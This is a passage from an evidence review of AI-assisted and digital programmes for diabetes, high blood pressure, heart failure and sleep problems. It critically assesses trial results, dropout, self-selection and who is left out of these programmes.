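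AI monitoring can be unreliable when it depends on patients' own records of what they eat. *Personalized nutrition in type 2 diabetes remission* (Shamanna, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) lists dietary data among the inputs to Twin Health's model. As with any food diary, patients can leave things out. If someone logs a meal of soup and bread as soup alone, the model will attribute the bread's effect on blood glucose to the soup. *Reducing bias and enhancing equity in AI-enabled precision nutrition*, a 2026 review, notes that a digital-twin platform for type 2 diabetes relied on meals that patients reported themselves, and that its developers described no method of correcting errors in those reports.

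A better test would give two groups the same support and vary only the food advice, a comparison that Pantalone and colleagues' trial lacks. NYU Langone Health has run a trial close to this design in 255 people with early-stage type 2 diabetes. One group received advice personalised to limit the rise in glucose after meals, another standard advice, and a third usual care, according to CenterWatch's *Personalized Dietary Management in Type 2 Diabetes*, which lists the trial as completed.

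### Large gains from human coaches in India

A programme can lower HbA1c substantially without a digital twin. Mehra, Raymond and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical outcomes of a digitally delivered structured lifestyle program*, randomly assigned 180 patients at four Indian diabetes clinics to usual care alone or usual care plus a 90-day programme run through the Sugar.Fit app. HbA1c fell by 1.46 points in the programme group and rose by 0.07 in the usual-care group. Doctors made no recorded changes to either group's drugs.

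The app mostly carried information between patients and staff. Patients photographed their meals and logged their weight and glucose, and nutritionists, fitness coaches and diabetes educators read the data and responded. The schedule included three phone calls a week and three video sessions a month. Patients had to walk for 15 to 30 minutes after main meals and fast for at least 12 hours overnight.

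This is a larger effect than Twin Health's, but the trial is weaker. Three people left the programme group, while 28 of the 90 in usual care did, and Mehra and colleagues analysed only those who finished. Patients who stay with usual care may differ from those who leave. Even if all 28 missing patients had improved by 1.46 points and the three who left the programme had not changed, the average fall would be 0.41 points in usual care and 1.41 in the programme group, still a difference of about 1.0 point.

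The groups were also unequal at the start, with an average HbA1c of 9.25% in the programme and 8.63% in usual care. By the end the averages were 7.79% and 8.70%. The groups differed by 0.9 points in their final levels and by 1.5 points in their change from the start. The difference remained highly significant after Mehra and colleagues adjusted for the starting level, but the true effect is probably between 0.9 and 1.5 points.

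The scores for distress about diabetes should be read with more caution. They fell from 2.35 to 1.78 in the programme group and rose from 1.70 to 1.97 in usual care. The groups started far apart and ended close together, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the change.

The large fall in HbA1c is also odd because patients lost only 1.5 kg on average, or 2% of their weight. Eating less carbohydrate and walking regularly after meals can lower glucose without much weight loss. Patients may also have taken their existing pills more reliably once someone was phoning them three times a week. The trial lasted only 90 days, and two of its lead authors work for Ragus Healthcare, a private company in Bengaluru.

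### Smaller gains in Germany and the United States

*Effects of coaching with data management system intervention or usual care* (Verket, Buitkamp and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar combination in Germany with much less contact. The app, Vivora, collected readings from glucose meters, scales, blood pressure monitors and activity trackers and displayed the trends. Diabetes assistants coached each patient by phone or video in about ten sessions, weekly at first and later monthly. The study did not require doctors to look at the data.

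After 26 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.9 points with the programme and 0.5 with usual care. The evidence for the difference is borderline. The paper gives the p-value as 0.044 in one place and 0.017 in another, and a calculation from the rounded averages gives about 0.06. The analysis also covers only the 90 of 114 people who had a follow-up test, with 16 of 59 missing from the programme and eight of 55 from usual care. If the missing patients' HbA1c had not changed, the average reductions would be 0.66 and 0.43 points, a difference of about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

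Faulty software probably weakened the programme. Phone updates stopped some devices from connecting automatically, and Verket and colleagues think these problems discouraged people from using the system. Users rated its usability 55 out of 100, below the average of 68. After a year the gap in HbA1c was still 0.4 points, though only 68 patients remained in the analysis. Weight, quality of life and distress did not differ significantly between the groups at either assessment. EvivaMed, which makes the app, funded the trial.

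*Telehealth yields modest improvements in diabetes outcomes* (Wong, 2026) reports a US trial that compared comprehensive telehealth with self-monitoring. The telehealth group did slightly better on glucose, blood pressure and weight, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Self-monitoring made the comparison harder for the programme, because people who measure their own glucose at home may already be getting part of what a programme offers. The trial took place in a fee-for-service setting, where US doctors are paid for each visit or procedure, so it is a fair indication of what a health system might get by adding telehealth to ordinary practice.

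Many other studies have no comparison group. Saboo, Sabharwal and colleagues (2026), in *App-Based Digital Therapeutics Integrating Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Glycemic Control*, followed 18 Indian patients through a 90-day programme with a glucose sensor, an app and human coaches. HbA1c fell by 0.59 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 1.18), which Saboo and colleagues call clinically meaningful. But they recruited people with an HbA1c between 7.5% and 9.5%, and Verket and colleagues' patients, recruited from almost the same range, improved by 0.5 points with no programme.

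### Software that adjusts insulin

The coaching programmes affect glucose by changing the patient's habits. Other systems change the treatment directly, which is a clearer job for software. Many people with type 2 diabetes take basal insulin, a long-acting insulin injected once a day. Doctors start with a low dose and raise it in small steps until the patient's morning glucose reaches a target. The steps are simple, but a clinic has to make them one at a time.

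If a patient starts on 10 units of insulin and needs 30, adding two units every three days takes 30 days. A doctor who sees the patient every three months and adds four units each time needs 15 months. Software that checks in daily can therefore do much better than usual care by applying the same kind of rule more often.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested an AI voice assistant for managing insulin doses in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management Among Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*. Patients reported their glucose and insulin use to a smart speaker at home, and the assistant told them what dose to take under a plan their clinician had set. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the assistant had reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. The typical patient with the assistant reached the right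 dose in 15 days, while most in usual care had not reached it by the end of the trial.

The study had only 32 patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and eight weeks is too short to show whether people keep talking to the speaker once the dose is right. The AI's role was to hold the conversation, and a nurse who phoned every day with the same dosing plan might have done as well, at much greater cost. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, describes a system closer to a digital twin in the ADVICE4U trial. Software recommended doses from past glucose readings, insulin and carbohydrate, but those patients had type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes almost no insulin.

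Automated insulin delivery also began in type 1 diabetes, and researchers have now tested it in type 2. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 319 people who already used insulin. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, and two-thirds switched to an automated system while the others kept taking insulin as usual. After 13 weeks, HbA1c had fallen by 0.9 points with the automated system and 0.3 points without it, a difference of 0.6 after adjustment. Time in range rose from 48% to 64% of the day with the automated system, an increase of almost four hours, and from 51% to 52% without it.

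This trial is the clearest evidence of what automation itself adds in type 2 diabetes. Both groups had sensors, so the difference must come from the pump and its algorithm, and nobody had to change their diet or respond to a coach. The result applies only to people who need insulin. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the pump, funded the trial.

### Why the results differ so much

| Programme | Starting HbA1c | Length | Change with programme | Change in comparison group |
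|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Health, US | 7.2% | 12 months | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Sugar.Fit, India | 9.3% (comparison group 8.6%) | 90 days | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| Vivora, Germany | 8.3% | 26 weeks | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Automated insulin delivery, North America | 8.2% | 13 weeks | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Saboo and colleagues' app programme, India | 8.1% | 90 days | −0.6 | none |

Much of the variation comes from the comparison groups. Sugar.Fit's advantage over usual care was 1.1 points larger than Vivora's. About half of that difference came from a larger fall in HbA1c among people in the programme. The rest came from usual care, which lowered HbA1c by 0.5 points in the German specialist centres but not in the Indian clinics, where patients saw a doctor about once every three months. An app will look better where usual care is limited, and it may actually be more useful there.

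The amount of human contact probably explains part of the rest. Sugar.Fit scheduled nearly as many conversations in its first three weeks as the average Vivora patient had in a year. Starting levels matter too. A patient who starts at 9.3% and falls by 1.5 points can still need more treatment, while one who starts at 7.2% and falls as far ends up in or near the normal range. By that standard, Twin Health's one-point advantage, from a low starting level and with fewer drugs, is the most impressive figure in the table.

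The way researchers express a result also affects how large it looks. In the Twin Health trial, HbA1c differed by one point between the groups, but success rates differed thirtyfold because success meant meeting both an HbA1c cut-off and a rule about drugs. Average changes in HbA1c are easier to compare between trials, but only if the reader knows whether the patients' drugs changed too. Drug use fell sharply in the Twin Health trial and stayed the same in the Sugar.Fit trial, while in the German trial each patient's own doctor made the decisions about drugs.

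Counting successful trials does not avoid these problems. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI across medicine and judged 40 positive. The 22 trials of systems that converse with patients or adapt to them, many for chronic diseases, gave the most consistent results. But only 12 of the 54 trials compared the AI with an active alternative such as a nurse-led programme. Another 30 compared it with standard care, and 12 with nothing or a waiting list. The trials were also too different for the reviewers to combine their results into an average effect.

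## What is the evidence for high blood pressure, heart disease and sleep problems?

Apps for high blood pressure lower it slightly more than ordinary care does, and activity trackers get people with chronic diseases to walk more. In heart failure, monitoring has kept patients out of hospital mainly where staff were ready to act on the readings. Software can improve sleep, but the evidence that this improves other diseases is weak.

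### Apps for high blood pressure

High blood pressure should suit automated care. Patients can measure it at home in a minute or two, and the reading is the quantity doctors are trying to lower. PHTI's *Digital Hypertension Mgmt Assessment Report* (2024) notes that accurate home cuffs are affordable and that many effective drugs are cheap generics. But busy clinics see each patient too rarely to make good use of these cuffs and drugs.

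A connected cuff is not enough by itself to control high blood pressure. The American Medical Association (AMA) describes a trial that compared ordinary home monitors with monitors that sent readings to a phone app. Neither group received clinical support, and after six months systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) had fallen by about 11 mmHg in both. According to the AMA, home readings do improve control when a health system adds help with medication or sends the readings to the clinical team.

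The 11 mmHg fall shows how much blood pressure can drop in people who join a study when their pressure is high. Leitner and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a fully automated coach that identified which habits most affected each person's blood pressure. *AI-Based Health Coaching Aids Blood Pressure Management* (Solomon, 2024) reports that average pressure among 141 users fell by 5.6 mmHg systolic and 3.8 diastolic in 12 weeks. The study had no control group, so the coach may have caused all, some or none of this fall.

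The time of year can also make an app look more or less effective than it is. Nomura and Sato studied a hypertension app in routine use in Japan (*Real-world effectiveness of digital therapeutics for hypertension management*). Older users' systolic pressure had fallen by 6.6 mmHg after 24 weeks, but they found that the season influenced the results. Blood pressure is usually lower in warm weather, so people who start an app in January will tend to improve by June even if the app has no effect.

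Controlled trials have found smaller or less certain effects. Persell and colleagues randomly assigned 333 American adults with uncontrolled high blood pressure to an AI coaching app or a simple tracking app, and both groups had home blood pressure monitors. After six months, systolic pressure was 2.0 mmHg lower with the AI coach, according to *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 4.9 lower to 0.8 higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The coached group reported 27 more minutes of exercise a week, which could also be due to chance, but they became more confident that they could control their blood pressure.

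*A Smartphone-Guided Digital Health Application for Hypertension* (2025) reports a larger effect from a German trial of the Vantis app in 98 patients at seven centres. After 13 weeks, systolic pressure had fallen 5.5 mmHg more with the app than with standard care. If these patients' readings varied as much as those in Persell's trial, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.5 mmHg. A benefit was also easier to show than in Persell's trial, where the control group already had a monitor and an app.

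In a pooled analysis of 26 randomised trials, phone apps, text messages and calls lowered systolic pressure by an average of 1.45 mmHg more than control after six months (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.18). In pooled trials of blood pressure drugs, each 5 mmHg fall cut heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a tenth. If the same holds for these interventions, a lasting fall of 1.45 mmHg would cut such events by about 3%. Among people with a 10% chance of such an event within five years, about 330 would have to maintain that fall for all five years to prevent one event. With a fall of 5.5 mmHg, the number would be about 90.

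Detecting a small effect takes a large trial. Based on the spread of results in Persell's trial, in which 297 people completed follow-up, researchers would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2 mmHg difference. A trial presented at the European Society of Cardiology's congress in August 2026 comes closer to this size. ESC's *The ELFIE-HYPERTENSION Trial* (2026) describes the intervention as an AI-enhanced, gamified app, and Syfrah, which carries a copy of the trial's registration, lists a planned enrolment of 930. By the same calculation, 930 people would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.3 mmHg if nobody dropped out.

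ELFIE recruited adults whose systolic pressure was at least 140 and whose doctors thought they should take their medication more reliably. The app combines an AI chat that gives information but no medical advice, personalised videos, step counts, family support and points that earn rewards. Usual care includes none of these, so comparing the two can test the whole package but cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of the rewards. The rewards may account for much of any benefit, because they can reinforce a simple act like taking a daily pill. The same congress session included MICArdiac, a randomised trial of an AI-enhanced app used with wearable devices, listed in ESC's *Blood pressure management with an artificial intelligence-enhanced app and wearable devices* (2026).

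Getting patients to use an app more does not necessarily change their habits. In one trial, push notifications to patients with high blood pressure nearly doubled their clicks and searches in the app over the next hour, and more than doubled their searches for low-salt food. The notifications had no effect on short-term physical activity or salt intake.

Changing medication is a more direct way to lower blood pressure. *A randomized controlled trial on the application of a chronic disease management platform* describes a platform, tested at a hospital in Nantong, China, that collects readings from home monitors, sends alerts about abnormal values and uses AI models to help doctors adjust medication. The programme also sends patients health messages by app, text, WeChat and phone, and asks them to explain the material back to check that they understood it. As with the hybrid diabetes programmes,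 a fall in blood pressure could come from the software, the teaching or a higher dose.

### Activity trackers

Step-counting watches and wristbands have better evidence behind them than most of the software built on them. Yang and Wang cite an umbrella review, which combines the findings of earlier reviews, covering 302 studies. People who used trackers took about 1,300 more steps a day and did about 58 more minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week. A separate analysis of 35 studies in people with or at risk of chronic disease found about 2,100 more steps a day, along with lower systolic blood pressure, smaller waists and less LDL cholesterol, the type that clogs arteries.

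In pooled trials, people with type 2 diabetes who were given only a step counter and some feedback walked about 1,600 more steps a day, which takes 16 minutes at 100 steps a minute. Their systolic pressure fell by about 2.5 mmHg, about as much as in Persell's trial, and effects on HbA1c were small or uncertain.

These gains are larger than the roughly 105 steps a day that prompts added in the first HeartSteps trial. Everyone in that trial already wore a tracker, so it measured only the effect of the prompts. The pooled trials mostly measure the combined effect of getting a device, setting a goal and watching the count, often with a coach as well. Yang and Wang report that trackers combined with feedback or coaching are more likely to produce lasting change than a device worn passively.

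The exact figures call for some caution because the umbrella review rated 72.5% of the reviews it included as having critically low methodological quality. Participants in these trials also know that researchers are counting their steps, and some will walk more for that reason until the trial ends.

Preventing heart attacks matters more than increasing step counts, but the evidence on heart attacks comes mostly from following large groups of people who wear devices. Those who move more have fewer heart attacks and live longer. Part of this link exists because illness makes people move less, sometimes years before a diagnosis. Yang and Wang conclude that such data can help identify who is at risk, which is a weaker claim than saying that giving people trackers would prevent disease.

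### Heart failure

In heart failure the heart pumps too weakly, and fluid collects in the lungs and legs. Patients often gain weight over several days before they become badly breathless. A doctor who sees the weight gain in time can raise the dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more urine, and may keep the patient out of hospital.

Software can detect some episodes of worsening heart failure early. The LINK-HF study, published in 2020, followed 100 patients who wore a sensor patch on the chest after leaving hospital. An algorithm learned each patient's normal pattern and flagged departures from it. It detected 76% to 88% of heart failure admissions, typically 6.5 days in advance, with a specificity of 85%. The study tested only the prediction, so it does not show whether acting on the alerts would have prevented the admissions.

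False alarms add to the staff time needed to act on alerts. Suppose a clinic monitors 500 patients, of whom 10 will be admitted to hospital in the next week or so. An algorithm that correctly flags 80% of those 10 and wrongly flags 15% of the others will produce 8 correct alerts and about 74 false ones. A nurse would have to contact about 82 people to reach the 8, and the clinic would still miss two.

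Earlier trials of monitoring without AI suggest that results depend heavily on how staff respond to the data. In Tele-HF, published in 2010, 1,653 patients recently in hospital received usual care or an automated phone system that asked about their symptoms and weight every day. Within six months, 52.3% of the monitored group had returned to hospital or died, against 51.5% with usual care. One in seven of the monitored patients never used the system. In TIM-HF2, a German trial published in 2018, 1,571 patients received usual care or remote monitoring by a telemedicine centre staffed around the clock. Monitored patients lost about 18 days a year to unplanned cardiovascular admissions or death, compared with 24 under usual care, and fewer of them died. The trials enrolled different patients and used different devices, but the round-the-clock staffing is a plausible reason for the better result.

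AI monitoring through ordinary watches is at a much earlier stage. Afnan Tariq, a cardiologist at the University of California, Irvine, presented the first results in patients from a system that works with any consumer wearable and needs no daily input from the patient. It reduced hospitalisations through earlier treatment, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AI turns wearable device data into actionable insights for heart failure patients*. First studies of this kind are poor evidence that a system reduces admissions, because doctors often enrol patients soon after a hospital stay, when their risk of another is highest and about to fall. A randomised trial against good usual care would show how much of the reduction was due to the system.

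AI in cardiology has a better record in hospitals. A review of 32 randomised trials, described in EMJ's *AI Boosts Cardiovascular Care Outcomes*, found that AI sped up diagnostic work by about 30 to 120 seconds and shortened hospital stays by 1.0 to 4.2 days. It also improved patient engagement and medication adherence. However, in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Johnson and Leeson describe the evidence on effectiveness in practice as inconsistent.

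### Detecting sleep apnoea with a watch

In sleep apnoea, a person's breathing stops or becomes shallow many times a night, usually because the airway closes. Many people who have it do not know. Some watches now check for signs of it. Samsung's measures drops in blood oxygen, while Apple's analyses 30 days of the small wrist movements that accompany disturbed breathing. US regulators authorised both in 2024.

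In Apple's validation study, its feature flagged 66% of people with moderate or severe sleep apnoea and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 users had the condition, 66 would get a correct warning, 34 would get none and about 14 of the others would get a false one. A warning is therefore a good reason to have a proper sleep test, but getting no warning is only weak evidence that a user doesn't have the condition.

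The usual treatment for sleep apnoea is continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), in which a machine blows air through a mask to keep the airway open. It reduces daytime sleepiness and lowers blood pressure by 2 or 3 mmHg on average. Its effect on heart disease is less certain. The SAVE trial, published in 2016, enrolled 2,717 people with apnoea and existing heart disease or a previous stroke. Over nearly four years, 17.0% of those given a machine had a heart attack, stroke or other cardiovascular event, compared with 15.4% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those given a machine used it for only 3.3 hours a night, which may have been too little to protect them.

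The watch can improve a chronic disease only if users complete all of these steps, and some drop out at each one. If half of the 66 correctly warned users have a test and half of those keep using a machine, about 16 of the original 100 get treated. If blood pressure falls by 2.5 mmHg in each of them, the average fall across all 100 is 0.4 mmHg. By the calculation used for Persell's trial, researchers would need about 30,000 people with apnoea to detect that difference. The evidence on watches and apnoea will therefore probably remain limited to how well watches detect the condition.

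### Digital treatment for insomnia

The best-supported treatment for long-term insomnia is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT-I), a course that changes the habits and worries that keep people awake. It works well as an app or website because much of it consists of simple rules. In sleep restriction, the central technique, someone who spends eight hours in bed but sleeps for five and a half limits their time in bed to five and a half hours. Once they sleep for most of that time, the program adds about 15 minutes a week. The program usually relies on a sleep diary instead of a watch and doesn't need AI.

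Randomised trials have repeatedly found that digital CBT-I relieves insomnia. The SLEPT trial (2017) tested whether it also lowers blood pressure in 134 people with raised blood pressure and poor sleep. After eight weeks, those who took the online course slept better than the comparison group, but their blood pressure had fallen no more than the comparison group's. A trial of that size could easily miss a fall of 2 mmHg, and eight weeks may be too short to see an effect, so the result rules out only a large benefit.

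### Automated advice from sleep data

Sleep advice generated from wearable data has the least evidence of the three. The HealthGuru chatbot study found better sleep over eight weeks, but most other studies have evaluated the advice without measuring its effect on sleep. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small models, one of which could run on a user's own device, on Fitbit records from 1,200 adults. Medical students rated the smallest model's advice 4.99 out of 5 for safety and 4.06 for overall quality. Nobody received the advice, so the study did not measure its effect on sleep or disease.

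The model's input is the user's age, sex and daily sleep and activity measurements, so it can't take account of a heart failure diagnosis or of a diuretic taken so late in the day that the user wakes to go to the toilet. It can mention such causes of poor sleep only as possibilities.

Users will also struggle to tell whether the advice worked. Tan and colleagues require at least 14 nights of data so that the software can compare one week with the previous one. Suppose Ruth's sleep varies by about an hour from night to night. Her two weekly averages would have to differ by about an hour for chance to be an unlikely explanation, and few people gain an hour of sleep from a tip about caffeine or bedtimes.

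### Why sleep has the weakest evidence

Sleep is harder to change on request than diet or exercise. A prompt can get someone out for a walk or into bed, but it can't make them fall asleep, and trying hard to sleep tends to keep people awake. The standard advice to spend longer in bed can make insomnia worse, which is why cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia (CBT-I) starts by limiting time in bed. An app that only reports a short night tells users about a problem but doesn't treat it.

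The link between sleep and disease is also hard to interpret. Yang and Wang note that studies using wearable data from UK Biobank and All of Us, two very large health research projects, link sleep to the risk of chronic disease but are largely observational. Poor sleep may be the result of the disease. People with heart failure become breathless when they lie flat, and high glucose makes people get up at night to urinate. In those patients, treating the disease may be the best way to improve sleep, and sleeping longer may do little for the disease.

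Measurement is also a problem, because watches and rings make their largest errors in people who lie awake, the patients a trial would recruit. Diabetes and blood pressure researchers can use HbA1c and cuff readings, which have a known relationship to later illness. Sleep researchers who want to show an effect on disease have to measure the disease as well, and the expected change is small. A trial would need about 1,200 people to detect a 2 mmHg fall in blood pressure and almost 5,000 to detect a 1 mmHg fall, while trials of a few hundred people can show improvements in insomnia within weeks.

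## Who keeps using these programmes, and who is left out?

In one trial, people were more likely to start and finish an automated course than a coach-led one. Outside trials, most people who install a health app stop using it within weeks, and companies' published results mostly describe the few who stay. Older people seem to use automated coaching more than younger ones. Researchers know much less about how people who are poor or disabled, or who don't read English, use these programmes.

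### Starting and finishing

In the Johns Hopkins trial, a larger share of people started the Sweetch app than started human coaching (93.4% against 82.7%), and a larger share completed it (63.9% against 50.3%). Neither gap is probably due to chance, since Ekwunife and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals of 4.2 to 17.3 percentage points for starting and 3.6 to 23.7 for completion. Nearly half of the app's lead in completion came from more people starting it. Among those who started, 68% completed the app and 61% completed the coaching.

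App users also started sooner, typically after 11 days, compared with 26 for the coached group. These figures come from EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, which summarises the trial team's 2026 follow-up paper on patients' experience in *npj Digital Medicine*. Eleven days is about as fast as the trial allowed, because the scale took 8 to 12 days to arrive. The coached group had to wait for the next course, and would probably have waited longer outside the trial.

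In other ways the trial made it easier to keep participants. Sweetch and the course providers could each contact a new participant up to five times to get them to register. Participants could earn up to $240 for attending study visits and wearing an activity monitor, according to Abusamaan and colleagues. The money didn't depend on using the programme, but it kept people in touch with the study.

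*Achieving clinically meaningful outcomes in digital health* (2026) reports that the median commercial health app keeps fewer than 10% of its users after 90 days. Retention is higher in studies of apps for chronic disease. *Attrition in Digital Self-Management Interventions* (2026) reports a pooled dropout rate of 43% across 17 such studies. A health system that only sends its patients a download link should expect something closer to the commercial figure than to the 63.9% in the trial.

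### How often people opened the app

Lalani and colleagues found that participants opened Sweetch on a median of 98 days in the first 11 months, or about nine days a month, and that use declined gradually over the year. The median is a little misleading because people tended towards the extremes. Of the 151 people in the analysis, 22 hardly ever opened the app and 14 opened it nearly every day.

The analysis also left out 32 of the 183 people assigned to the app because they had no 12-month results or had started a drug that could affect their weight or glucose. If all 32 had hardly used the app, the median for the whole group would be about 70 days.

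Days of use are only a rough measure of how much coaching someone received. One person can act on a prompt to take a walk without opening the app, because the prompt appears on the phone's screen. Another might open the app every morning to check their weight and ignore all the advice.

In Abusamaan and colleagues' trial, the third of users who used the app least had a median age of 52, and the third who used it most had a median age of 65. The researchers had expected younger people who were comfortable with technology to do better with the app. Lark, which sells another automated coach, has reported the same age pattern among its own customers in *Older Adults Engage With Personalized Digital Coaching Programs*. Lalani and colleagues suggest that older people may have more time or feel a greater need. Abusamaan's trial admitted only people aged 18 to 75 with a fairly recent smartphone,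 so it can't show how an 80-year-old, or an older person without such a phone, would manage.

People who used the app least had a higher median body mass index (33.5) than those who used it most (30.8). This is a problem for a prevention programme, because people with a higher body mass index are more likely to develop diabetes. Lalani and colleagues warn that automated programmes could widen health gaps if they mainly benefit people whose risk is already lower.

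### Why heavy users did better

People who opened the app on more than 175 days were more likely to succeed on the trial's main outcome than those who opened it on 49 or fewer (odds ratio 2.59, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01). If 25% of the light users succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that 46% of the heavy users did, with a confidence interval of 27% to 67%.

The app may have caused some of this difference, but people chose how much to use it, so motivation could explain heavy users' results, as it could completers' results. Success can also lead people to use the app more, since weighing yourself is more pleasant when you are losing weight. Lalani and colleagues adjusted for body mass index, HbA1c and activity at the start, but too few participants succeeded for them to adjust for age as well, and they could not adjust for motivation. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

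Workplace wellness programmes show how strong this self-selection can be. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* describes two randomised trials in which 35% and 56% of eligible employees took part. In the University of Illinois trial, employees who joined had spent less on medical care in the previous year and gone to the gym more often than those who didn't. Comparing the two groups would have made the programme seem responsible for differences that existed before it began.

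Random assignment avoids this problem because it puts about the same share of determined people in each group. Overall, the app group had 24 more completers than the coached group but no higher success rate (31.7% against 31.9%). The trial was too small to show that the extra use achieved nothing. Among app users, completers succeeded about 14 percentage points more often than the rest. Even if completing the app caused that whole difference, the extra completers would add only about three successes among 183 people, or less than two percentage points.

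Ekwunife and colleagues advise treating engagement and clinical effect as separate questions for now. They note that in a pooled analysis of digital mental health programmes, people who engaged more generally did better, but this could also reflect self-selection. A better test would randomly assign some app users to receive extra encouragement, such as a monthly phone call. If the call made them use the app more and they lost more weight, that would be good evidence that use itself helps, provided the call did not help them in any other way.

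### Preference for a human coach

On a 30-item questionnaire, participants rated human coaching higher than the app in every area, with the widest gap in overall satisfaction. The app's best score was lower than the coaches' worst, according to EMJ. After 12 months, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the automated programme.

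Most participants compared a programme they had used with one they had to imagine. Some of the app group may have pictured an attentive personal coach rather than a video call with a dozen other people at a fixed time. Even so, the preference for a coach is hard to dismiss, because it appeared in both groups and the coached group knew what coaching was like. Nearly a third of people with a coach would rather have had an app, which is an argument for offering both.

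Sweetch didn't try to hold a conversation or build a relationship, which may explain part of the gap. But users won't necessarily like a programme that does try. *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Acceptability of Perfect Fit* (2026) tested a virtual coach for smoking and physical activity in the Netherlands. Acceptance among 77 users averaged −0.27 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the coach's relationship with the user was the lowest-rated item. Newer coaches built on LLMs converse much better, so users may rate them differently.

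App users valued measurement. Of the 128 people who answered a survey at 12 months, half agreed that the connected scale had helped them reach their goals, and 47% said the same of weight tracking, but only 29% did of the AI's push notifications. Most were neutral or negative about the leaderboards and competitions, so the people who missed human company in the app don't seem to have found a substitute in its social features.

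### Missing weights in company data

Unlike a randomised trial, which has to account for everyone it enrolled, a company reporting on its own customers can count only those who sent in results. Lark, for example, had a 12-month weight for only 414 of the 3,933 members it studied.

On its website, Lark advertises an average weight loss of 5.3% after 12 months and says that 40% of members lose at least 5%. A footnote limits both figures to members who met the CDC's qualification criteria, which required completing at least four lessons and staying for at least nine months. Among the 414 people with a 12-month weight, those who met the criteria lost 5.3% and the others 3.3%. Since the overall average was 4.1%, fewer than 200 people can have met them. The advertised 40% is therefore at most about 80 people, or 2% of those who enrolled. Other members will also have lost 5% without reporting it,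 but their number is unknown.

People who drop out probably differ from those who stay. Suppose an app has no effect, and its users' weights change over a year by an average of zero, with a standard deviation of 5%. If only the third who lost the most are still weighing themselves at the end, their average loss will be about 5.5%. Real dropout is less selective, but it could still account for much of a 4% or 5% average loss.

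Researchers can also exclude people at the start. *Weight loss and modeled cost savings in a digital diabetes prevention program*, a later study of Lark, includes only members who had sent in a first weight and completed at least one lesson, so people who signed up and did nothing don't count as failures. In the trial of WhatsApp messages in rural India, the reported completion rate of 96.9% is the share of people left after the researchers removed 34 who never started, all from the group that received standard messages.

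Better follow-up is possible, even among people on low incomes. *Evaluation of a Digital Diabetes Prevention Program Adapted for Low-Income Patients, 2016–2018* reports 12-month data for 149 (66%) of the 227 people enrolled in a digital course with human coaches.

### Income and place

Lark's own research suggests that an app can reach poorer areas. *Area deprivation levels of members of a fully digital diabetes prevention program* (Pickus, Lockwood and Graham, 2025) compares the neighbourhoods of 42,219 Lark members with those of insured Americans in general. Among members with commercial insurance, 19.2% lived in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods, compared with 13.2% of the comparison population. Among those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the figures were 50.0% and 26.6%.

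This is useful but limited evidence against the idea that only well-off people sign up. Prediabetes is more common in deprived areas, so an app that attracted eligible people equally everywhere would still have more members there. The 844 Medicaid members also came from only seven states and Washington, D.C., while the comparison group came from the whole country. If those states are poorer than average, part of the difference reflects where Lark had contracts. Pickus and colleagues used neighbourhood data rather than each person's income, and they excluded uninsured adults, whom they estimated at 24 million.

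They also didn't study whether members in deprived areas kept using the app or lost weight. There is some reason to worry that people in deprived areas use such apps less, because commercially insured members in the most deprived areas had an average body mass index of 38.2, against 32.9 in the least deprived, and heavier people used Sweetch less. No study in Ekwunife and colleagues' review had enough participants to show whether AI coaching works differently for people on low incomes.

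Some obstacles lie outside the app. Iglesias-Cans, Loughnane and colleagues (2025), in *A lifestyle-based needs assessment of two European communities*, surveyed people in an Irish town and a Romanian city before introducing a coaching app. People in lower socioeconomic groups more often had trouble affording healthy food or finding safe places to exercise outdoors. A suggestion to go for a walk is of little use to someone with no safe place to walk. Both communities were keen on digital coaching, but the Romanian team sent its survey only by email and WhatsApp, so it could not reach people who were offline.

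There is also little evidence on rural users, although the shortage of local courses makes them obvious candidates to benefit. One study of 7,266 Lark members found similar weight loss in rural and other areas, between 4.5% and 5%, but it had no control group. The Johns Hopkins trial included a hospital that serves some rural patients, but its 368 participants were too few to give a separate result for them.

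### Language, digital skills and disability

The Johns Hopkins trial required participants to read English, and Lark added a Spanish version only after Pickus and colleagues had finished their study. Of Lark's members, 8.7% of the commercially insured and 1.4% of those on Medicaid identified as Hispanic, compared with about a fifth of Americans. Pickus and colleagues acknowledge that uptake among ethnic minorities was low. Lalani and colleagues found no significant difference in use by race, but their analysis included only 35 Black and three Hispanic participants, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

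The same caution applies to education and digital skills. People with less education used Sweetch about as much as others, but only 22 of the 151 participants had no education beyond high school. Recruitment also favoured people who were already online. Nearly half joined after a message through their hospital's patient portal, and at least another quarter came through social media, the study's website or an online recruitment firm. Someone who struggles to log in to a portal would probably never have heard of the trial. Similarly, in the digital course for low-income patients, 23 of the 253 people who agreed to take part never completed their online profile.

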